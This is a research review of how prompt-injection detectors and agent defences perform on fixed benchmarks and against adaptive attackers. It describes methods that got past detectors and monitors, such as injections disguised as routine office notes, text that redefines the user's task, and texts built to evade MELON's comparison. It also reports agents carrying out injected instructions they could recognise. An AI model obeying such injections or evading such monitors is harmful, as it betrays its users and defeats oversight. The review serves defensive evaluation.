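τ-bench originally had no attacks at all. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had a language model play a customer of a retailer or an airline, with private instructions about who it is and what it wants. The agent talks to this customer and changes orders or bookings in a database, following a written company policy. It succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

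Liu adapted τ-bench for detectors by adding InjecAgent's attacks to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. Liu runs the correct tool calls directly, so nobody plays the customer. Liu's tests measure whether a detector flags the text, rather than whether a model obeys the attack, as in the original benchmarks.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors and the two judges described earlier. The detectors included the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and several from 2026 built for agents. Liu excluded two other detectors because they flagged every passage of ordinary software documentation.

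Both agent benchmarks list the correct tool calls for every task, and Liu ran these calls with and without planted attacks to get the labelled outputs described earlier. Any alarm on an output from a run without attacks is false. Liu first labelled the outputs by simply searching for the attack text, but this marked every output with one of AgentDojo's main attacks as harmless. A detector that caught those outputs would have seemed to be raising false alarms.

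To compare detectors, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless outputs, then measured how many injections it caught. Averages over all thresholds can be misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors that looked strong on such averages but performed much worse when the researchers allowed few false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one of two detectors was weaker overall but better at low false-positive rates. The same study confirms that alarms are much less reliable when attacks are rare. For the detector that was better overall, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 89% with nine harmless texts per injection to 7% with 999.

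The table gives Liu's results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The share of harmless tasks stopped includes every task with at least one false alarm at the default threshold. The other columns use the threshold that gives 1% false positives.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, τ-bench | Injections flagged, AgentDojo | Injections flagged, τ-bench | Injections flagged, BIPIA |
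|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
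| Judge (Qwen, 7B) | not reported | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama, 8B) | not reported | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses 98% of AgentDojo's injections. This mistake is realistic, because a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison cited by Liu used two of BIPIA's tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks and almost never stops a harmless task, but it misses most of BIPIA's injections.

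Five of the fifteen detectors would stop more than half of the harmless tasks on at least one agent benchmark. The worst, JasperLS, would stop 98% of them on AgentDojo and nearly all on τ-bench, so an agent using it would be safe mainly because it could complete almost no tasks.

Liu measured how well rankings carry over with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of detectors. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, the correlation is

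$$\frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The rank correlation for detection was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so the order of two detectors on one benchmark predicted their order on the other no better than chance. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.28 for detection, with about 64% of pairs in the same order, and 0.67 for false-positive rates, with about 83% in the same order. With only fifteen detectors, none of the detection correlations is statistically significant. A moderate relationship could still exist, but these results don't justify relying on one when choosing a detector.

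The individual detection rates are also imprecise. The main AgentDojo set has 585 harmless outputs, so the threshold for 1% false positives depends on the five or six that score highest. The Llama judge gave a few harmless outputs high scores, which makes its 95% confidence interval as wide as 27% to 75%. The gap between PIGuard's 2% and Horizon-Labs' 82% is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but another sample could easily change the order of Wolf Defender and Prismor on AgentDojo.

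### The "Password updated" alarm

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record containing the message "Password updated." PIGuard gave this harmless output its maximum score. If an alarm stops the task, the user has to finish it by hand. If the system only drops the flagged output, the agent gets no confirmation that the password was changed and may try to change it again.

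False alarms like this one also explain why PIGuard catches so few attacks at a strict threshold. Besides the 585 harmless outputs, the AgentDojo set has 432 injected ones. At the default threshold, PIGuard flags about 316 of the injected outputs, or 73%, but it also flags 117 of the harmless ones. To keep the false-alarm rate within 1%, an operator can allow only five false alarms and has to raise the threshold above the scores of the other 112. Only nine of the injected outputs score that high. No other threshold solves this, because PIGuard gives too many harmless outputs scores as high as those of the attacks.

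Part of the problem is formatting. AgentDojo returns its records with a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20% to 7%, while it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron, which accepts a label for the source of a text, flagged 86% of harmless τ-bench outputs when the label was "other" and 4% when it was "tool result". An operator can make such changes at no cost, but they barely improved detection at strict thresholds. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3% of AgentDojo's injections when its threshold was set to allow 1% false positives.

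A test on ordinary prose would not have revealed ProtectAI v2's high false-positive rates on agent benchmarks. The detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench.

### What the detectors had seen in training

PIGuard scores high on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu found them by searching the training data, which PIGuard's developers had published, for the openings of BIPIA's attacks and documents. The inputs are complete emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks and some without. They include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, along with 31% of the clean emails.

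PIGuard's training data contains none of the attacks from the test half, in line with the usual rule of keeping training and test data apart. Liu's 95.1% comes from the test half alone, and including the training half raises it only to 97.9%. The split makes little difference because the attacks in both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document, so a detector that has learned what BIPIA inputs look like does well on both.

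InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions help test whether PIGuard benefits from training on the attack strings themselves or on the whole form of the input. Its training data includes 53 of them, but as short prompts attached to a generic task, not inside tool outputs. In Liu's τ-bench set, all 62 appear in product names. PIGuard flagged 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of those whose attack was not, so training on the strings gave no visible advantage. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, although only nine of the instructions were absent from the training data, and they might happen to be easier to detect.

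Horizon-Labs is the other detector whose training data Liu could examine. Its developers trained it on five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of BIPIA's attack strings, AgentDojo's attack templates or InjecAgent's instructions in those datasets, yet Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Its training data has the same form as those benchmarks, structured tool output with an instruction inside.

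Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble the ones they learned from. This fits both audited detectors and Prismor, whose developers trained it on injections in ordinary prompts. Prismor does well on AgentDojo, where the attacks are blunt commands to the model, and badly on InjecAgent's plainer requests. Other results in the table fit less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20% on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet its larger version caught most injections on both agent benchmarks with hardly any false alarms. The form of the training data clearly matters, but a buyer can't predict how well a detector will perform from that alone.

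Searching training data for exact copies also misses paraphrases, and most developers publish too little of their data to allow any search. The Llama judge can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks, because its training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out. Its 55% result on AgentDojo must therefore reflect some general ability.

That ability has large gaps. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA attacks that ask for a harmless but unrelated task, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other method caught at most 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16% of those that plant code to alter the user's system. PIGuard is the only method that covers all of BIPIA's groups, but it is also the one known to have trained on BIPIA, so its broad coverage probably won't extend to other kinds of text.

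### Internal signals on attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Liu's labels record only whether an injection is present. In their comparison of five internal signals, mentioned earlier, Gupta and Tembey also recorded whether the model followed the injection. Each of their test prompts contains a trusted task, usually to summarise or analyse something, and outside content with an attack in it. The tests involve no tools. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, checked each response twice, and a third time in doubtful cases, to decide whether it had materially carried out the attacker's request. A response that quoted, translated or refused the injection did not count as following it.

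Qwen followed 800 of its 2,000 attacks and Gemma followed 569. Gupta and Tembey scored each signal on the two groups separately, against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, failed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
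| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The exposure probe, by Dong and colleagues, reads the model's state just before it answers. Role Confusion measures whether the model represents outside text as if it were the operator's. Like Attention Tracker, both gave higher scores to attacks that the model followed. J-Lens, which looks for concepts such as "fake" or "injection" inside the model, and PIShield gave higher scores to attacks that failed. A model that has recognised an attack is often about to refuse it, so an attack can pose little danger even when the signs of recognition are strong.

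Attention Tracker and PIShield have nearly opposite strengths on Qwen, but their overall AUROCs are almost identical, at 0.794 and 0.793, so the overall score does not show the difference. An analyst who reviewed PIShield's alarms from the highest score down would tend to start with attacks that Qwen had already resisted.

So PIShield and J-Lens mostly track whether an injection is present, and Attention Tracker comes closest to tracking whether the model follows it. These descriptions are based on how the scores behave, not on what their designers intended. None of the five was trained on examples of compliance, and Dong and colleagues trained their probe to detect presence. A signal that tracks presence can still be useful against dangerous attacks. On Gemma, PIShield separated even the attacks that the model followed from harmless text slightly better than Role Confusion did.

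The results for Gemma need some caution because Gupta and Tembey strengthened part of the test set. Gemma originally followed only 335 attacks, so they took failed attacks, added a line presenting the planted instruction as authoritative, and kept 234 that then worked. These attacks are no longer strictly fixed, though the changes were based only on the model's responses, never a detector's. About 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma therefore contain an added line, and a signal could be reacting to its wording. On Qwen the share is under 7% and the pattern is the same, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

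Gupta and Tembey also cite a more direct test by Qin and colleagues, who trained separate detectors for presence and for compliance on six models. The presence detector separated attacks from clean text perfectly, but its AUROC for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the compliance detector. An operator who wants alarms about compliance should therefore train the detector on examples of compliance, which means running the agent on many attacks and recording what it does.

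### Six defences in a simulated bank

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, ran whole agents on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They paired 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and wrote each attack in four styles, for 576 runs per model. Without a defence, the agents called the attacker's tool in 82% to 100% of runs.

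Two of the six defences, a keyword filter and a judge, are detectors. The other four change the text the agent reads by adding a warning to the prompt, reminding the agent of the user's request after each tool output, paraphrasing the output, or putting markers around outside text. The comparison of all six covers three models, and no defence helped noticeably. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the attacks worked in 97.4% of runs without a defence and in 98.4% to 100% with one. On Qwen3-14B, they worked in 81.9% of runs without a defence and in 83.0% to 88.7% with one.

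Zhu and colleagues suggest that some defences distract the agent and make it easier to hijack. The evidence is mixed. On Qwen3-14B, repeating the user's request led to six more hijacked runs out of 576, which could be chance. Marking outside text led to 39 more, which is less likely to be chance. Distraction is a plausible explanation for a defence that adds text to the agent's context, but less so for a judge or a keyword filter, which should only be able to stop an attack or let it through.

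The judge's failure is also hard to compare with Liu's results, in which judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught more than half of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues report the hijack rate with the judge in place, but not how often the judge flagged injections or harmless outputs. The judge may have missed nearly all the injections, or the system may have done little in response to its verdicts.

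Their measure of success may also inflate the rates for the weaker models. It counts a run as hijacked if the injection leads the agent to call the attacker's chosen tool, while AgentDojo's own check requires that the attacker's goal be achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models were often harder to attack because they failed at the attacker's task too. In the newer study, the three models with hijack rates of 100% completed at most 31% of their users' tasks, so they may have called the attacker's tool without always getting the details right.

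In 89% to 100% of the hijacked runs, depending on the model, the agent called the attacker's tool in the next step after reading the injection, so a detector would have had to act before that step. Warning words such as "suspicious" or "should not" appeared in the agent's written reasoning in fewer than 9% of hijacked runs on every model, so someone reading that reasoning to catch attacks would have missed most of them.

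Zhu and colleagues recommend classifiers on the agent's activations instead. Classifiers applied to the activations at the point where the tool output arrives caught 86% to 100% of hijacked runs at a 5% false-positive rate. But the training and test runs came from the same 16 tasks, nine goals and four attack styles, so this test has the same weakness as PIGuard's score on BIPIA. The results also don't show whether the classifiers detect the agent's compliance with an injection or only the injection's presence, because nearly every injected run ended in a hijack.

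### What fixed attacks can and cannot show

The false-alarm rates are the most dependable results of these tests because they don't depend on what an attacker might write. However, the format of the data can affect them, and both agent benchmarks return tidy synthetic records, while real web pages and software responses are messier. Liu therefore expects the absolute rates to change in real use, but the same detectors to raise too many alarms.

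Fixed attacks can also show which of two detectors is better on a known set of texts, as long as neither has trained on similar ones. A low score is useful too, because if a detector misses attacks that have been public for two years, evaluators can reject it without testing it against a cleverer attacker.

A high score can reflect weaknesses in the test more than the strength of the defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports perfect security on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, τ-bench and a fourth benchmark with two simple filters, one on what the agent sends to its tools and one on what the tools return. Six months later, Zhu and colleagues found that almost none of the defences they tested worked in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different defences and somewhat different attacks, but reading only one would give a very wrong idea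 of the problem. *Indirect Prompt Injections* attributes its perfect scores partly to weak attacks, flawed measures of success and software bugs in the benchmarks.

When they released AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack but is still not robust. In their tests, small changes in wording had large effects. An attack that called the user by the wrong name succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 46% when it used no name. Picking the best of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by another ten percentage points. Real attackers can try far more wordings, so Liu treats all the detection rates in that study as upper bounds.

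These benchmarks also leave out some kinds of manipulation, because their attacks are all instructions of some sort. They don't include a forged invoice with a real supplier's name on it, or a fake finance director who writes again an hour later to ask why the payment hasn't gone out. A detector could catch every injection in all four test sets and still miss both of these attacks.

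## Laboratory tests with attackers who adapt

In a test with a fixed set of attacks, developers can study the attack texts, train a detector on similar ones and adjust its threshold, but nobody rewrites the attacks that fail. Outside the laboratory, an attacker who sees that an email had no effect can send a different one the next day.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on 1,024 tasks whose pages contain injections, taken mostly from real websites. The original injections worked on GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of the tasks. When an automated attacker could rewrite each failed injection and try again, up to 64 attempts in all, the success rate rose to 65.23%.

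### What an adaptive test has to specify

A figure such as 65% means little unless the reader knows what information the attacker had, what feedback the attacker received after each attempt, how many attempts the test allowed and what counted as success.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker with full access can read the model's weights and internal states, one with partial access sees its outputs and their probabilities, and one with the least access sees only the final text or verdict. Tests also differ in what the attacker knows about the task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor which defence the agent has, if any. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, give their attacker the exact request, which makes it easier to write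 an injection that fits. They chose this setting to find the weaknesses that remain in models that resist most prewritten attacks, and they warn that the resulting success rates don't estimate the risk in real use.

The attacker in AutoDojo learns only how often an injection succeeded. This is realistic, since an attacker who diverts payments can see how many arrive. Nasr and colleagues gave one of their attackers the detector's score after every attempt. Few real attackers would get those scores from a company's system, though they could get them by running their own copy of a public detector. The number of attempts also varies, from six rounds of revision in AutoDojo to as many as 601 attempts per scenario in AutoPI.

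Attack success rates depend on how a test defines success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which, to count as successful, most attacks had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge decided whether an agent had followed an unmodified injection, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on at least 19.74% of pages. Their adaptive test instead checked whether the agent had met the attacker's specific goal, and unmodified injections achieved that on Sonnet 5 in only 2.05% of tasks. The samples and set-ups differed, but the stricter check is probably the main reason for the gap.

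### How a small success rate grows

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. An agent that resists 99% of attempts can therefore be an easy target for an attacker who can keep trying.

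Several sources give measured rates for both one attempt and many, so they can be used to check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these rates from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface, from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a passage from the Opus 5 card. The last three rows of the table come from Chen and colleagues.

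| Agent | First attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5, web pages | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, web pages | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
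| Kimi K2, web pages | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

For the Claude models, the measured rates are below the formula. One reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's average success rate per attempt is 4.7% because attacks work 47% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. After ten attempts the attacker has broken almost all of that tenth, and the other 90 attempts achieve nothing. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own rate $p_i$ and the average is $\bar{p}$, then

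$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k.$$

The results for Opus 4.5 fit this explanation. The first ten attempts behave almost as if they were independent, but the next ninety raise the attack success rate much less than the formula predicts, presumably because some scenarios are very hard to break.

Adaptation has the opposite effect. The inequality assumes a constant success rate in each scenario, but an attacker who learns from failures raises it. That probably explains why the measured rates for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 are two to three times what independent attempts would give. Both effects can occur in the same test, so the rate for 100 attempts has to be measured and can't be calculated from a published rate for one.

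### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Three add text to the prompt, and three train the model to resist known attacks. Four are detectors: ProtectAI's, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. DataSentinel and MELON rely on the attacker not knowing something, such as the secret key or the neutral prompt described earlier. Two of the twelve are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

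All the attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results, and revised the best ones. The first used the model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. It had five tries in each of 32 sessions per example. The third used a language model to mutate the most promising earlier texts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attackers they thought most likely to work.

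Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero. The search attack got past Prompt Guard, Model Armor and ProtectAI's detector more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes that presented the attacker's task as a routine step in the user's task. A detector can't flag such notes without also flagging a lot of harmless correspondence.

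DataSentinel was trained only against an attacker that swapped tokens in a short string. The reinforcement-learning attacker wrote fluent text that redefined the user's task so that the attacker's version seemed to be the same task. This text bypassed the detector in every case, and the protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence. By chance, some texts triggered the harmful tool call only in the run that contained the user's request, so MELON found no match between its two runs. When the attacker knew how MELON works, it wrote texts meant to have different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

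On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants also produced 123 successful injections against detectors in the strictest setting and 69 against MELON. These counts show that the defences can fail, but they don't show which is stronger, because they depend on how many people tried and for how long.

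These results are strong evidence that none of the twelve defences stops a determined attacker, but weaker evidence about what an operator would experience. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power and tested whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. They also note that success rates for different defences are not necessarily comparable, because the benchmarks differ. They still recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger defence, since detectors are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

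### AutoDojo and the weaker attacker

Ma and colleagues tested whether a much less powerful attacker would also succeed. Their program starts from known injections and ranks them by how often each one worked. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then guesses why the others failed and writes a new version. After six rounds, the program keeps the best result. The same injection has to work on agents serving different user requests, because someone who plants text in a hotel review doesn't know who will read it.

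On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard fixed attacks, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao helped develop both AutoDojo and PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make PIGuard look bad. Switching from the fixed attacks to AutoDojo's raised the attack success rate from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections from tool outputs.

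PIGuard still cut the success rate of AutoDojo's attacks by almost half, from 52.4% on the same agent without any defence. But PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. With a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, attacks on PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' 71% came from a better-informed attacker with more resources. The success rate against PIGuard therefore depends on the agent and the attacker.

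A useless defence can also look good if the agent's model already resists the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so the success rate was also near zero with every defence tested on that model.

Detection also depends on the user's request. Some requests in AgentDojo specify an action and all its details, such as changing an address to one that the user supplies. Others leave the action to outside text, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address. PIGuard let through 17.3% of AutoDojo's attacks on the fully specified requests and 54.2% on the open-ended ones. When a user has asked the agent to do everything on a list, an attacker can add an ordinary-looking item to it.

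Four of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested limit what the agent can do instead of looking for suspicious text. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request. DRIFT plans a sequence of calls and checks departures from it. ROPE tracks where information came from, so that untrusted text can't determine a sensitive action. Attack success rates against each of these three defences stayed at or below 11% for every type of request. The fourth, CaMeL (described earlier), was the most effective defence overall.

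These defences also stop agents from completing some harmless tasks. CaMeL caused the largest loss on four of the five models. DRIFT lowered the share completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7. Most of ROPE's developers also worked on AutoDojo, so an outside test is useful. Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had worked on an undefended Qwen agent, and 8.3% succeeded against ROPE, 7.7% against Progent and 2.6% against DRIFT. They didn't adapt the injections to the defences, so a real attacker could do better. In their tests, the three defences also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by far more, between 18 and 32 percentage points. The security of these designs appears to carry over to another agent better than their small effect on harmless tasks does.

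### Page views, languages and rewritten web injections

Browser agents may read a web page as HTML, Markdown (a simpler text format), a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page originally meant for screen readers. BrowseSafe++ provides all four views of 38,675 page pairs. The two pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. A detector therefore can't score well just by picking up on differences in topic or type of site between attacked and clean pages, as it could on many earlier test sets.

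The view affects which attacks a detector finds. GPT-OSS, a small open OpenAI model acting as a judge, found 73.7% of the injections in its best single view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted, but each added view also creates another chance of a false alarm. Across models, Markdown lowered detection by 14 to 16 percentage points for some subtler attack types, such as those that try to change the agent's role, and by 4 points for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. Some models did even worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 score of 78 on its best text view and 38 on screenshots, on a scale from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

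Large models still raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models in every text view, about 91, but it flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but had a lower F1 of 84 to 87. A small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the same collection had a higher F1 than both, at 93 to 98, and flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages. Its training and test pages came from one source, which gave it the same advantage that PIGuard has on BIPIA. Nobody had rewritten the injections in these tests to get past a detector.

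Detectors might also learn to treat a change of language as a warning sign. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. A detector that relied on this difference would raise false alarms on ordinary multilingual pages and miss attacks translated into the page's language. The main results compare page views, not languages, so they don't measure how much detectors rely on this clue.

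Models can obey injected instructions that they are able to detect. Chen and colleagues had the same models classify a page and, in a separate run, carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged that injection in the classification run. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step that can stop the agent, rather than rely on a capable model to protect itself.

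The adaptive test used seven agents. Unmodified injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, while rewritten ones succeeded on 30.66% of tasks for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 78.81% to 95.41% for the other five. The unmodified injections weren't written for these tasks and agents, so their low success rates don't mean they were badly written.

Many of the successful attacks only changed what the agent told its user, though that can still do harm, for example if the agent gives a false answer about a supplier's bank details. When the attacker's goal was to alter data or take some other lasting action, the success rate fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5, but stayed between 59% and 91% for the other models.

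### Counting different ways in

An attacker can get a high success rate by using one reliable trick in every scenario. This shows that the agent is vulnerable, but a developer who trains the agent on those attacks may fix only that trick. Damianakis and Psounis therefore measured both how often attacks succeed and how many kinds succeed. They used their own list of 34 techniques, from false authority to text that imitates the format of a system message.

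Damianakis and Psounis compared their program, AutoPI, with three others on AgentDojo, using an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The most successful attacker, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios but covered only 21 techniques. AutoPI in its broad mode succeeded in 42.9% and covered 31 techniques. When it kept rewriting one strong starting text, it succeeded in 68.2% but covered only 20. Success rates were measured with equal amounts of computing, and coverage was measured over longer runs. Damianakis and Psounis also built the list AutoPI searches, which favours it on coverage. AutoPI still covered the most techniques when they compared equal numbers of successes and had a separate model label the texts with no indication of which program had written them.

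A detector should be judged on the variety of attacks that get past it as well as on the attack success rate. Damianakis and Psounis cite another red-teaming study, *ASPIRE*, in which PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than two other defences but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three defences reduced the number of attack methods that worked. They also cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which held out against a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one technique. Even 150 adaptive attempts had failed to reveal much of what that technique could do.

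Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker much. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a single fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios. AutoPI's broad search succeeded in 6 (6.2%) after about 44,500 runs of the agent, and no other attacker did better. Qwen3.6-35B wrote the attack texts, so a stronger model or a skilled person might succeed more often. Still, the results are good evidence that some recent models are hard to manipulate with publicly available tools.

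### Competitions and developers' own figures

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition on Gray Swan's platform, sponsored by several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

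Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded, so counting submissions instead of attempts makes the reported rate four times as high. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. But participants could switch scenarios at any time, so this doesn't mean that attacks on any single scenario would eventually succeed.

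Developers also run their own adaptive tests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs such attacks against versions of Gemini. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed results, including rates with and without safeguards around the model. In the next table, the first row comes from Anthropic and the other two come from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards.

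| Model and setting | Measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | share of attacks that succeed | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, with extended reasoning | success per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The safeguards clearly help, and help a great deal in the browser, but not all of the improvement can be credited to detectors. Damianakis and Psounis describe large developers' protection for their models as a mixture of classifiers, policy checks and requests for user confirmation. Safeguards can also do little when poorly matched to the attack. An earlier set for the browser lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

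The table's rows are not comparable because the tests and settings differ. The browser figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 come from different tests, so they do not show that Opus 4.8 is four times as vulnerable. VentureBeat gives rates from the later test for several models, and Opus 4.8 did better than the older Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was 50.7%. The setting matters as much as the test. Attackers often broke Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, but all 200 of their attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

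The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. These scenarios aren't a random sample of what attackers might do. Even if they were, a true success rate of up to 2.3% could still produce that result, and this calculation doesn't account for an attacker who finds a new technique. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

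These comparisons appear in Anthropic's own system card, and developers choose which tests to run and publish. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported only one figure on prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Anthropic's card reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. The model would seem far safer to someone who saw only OpenAI's figure than to someone who saw only Anthropic's.

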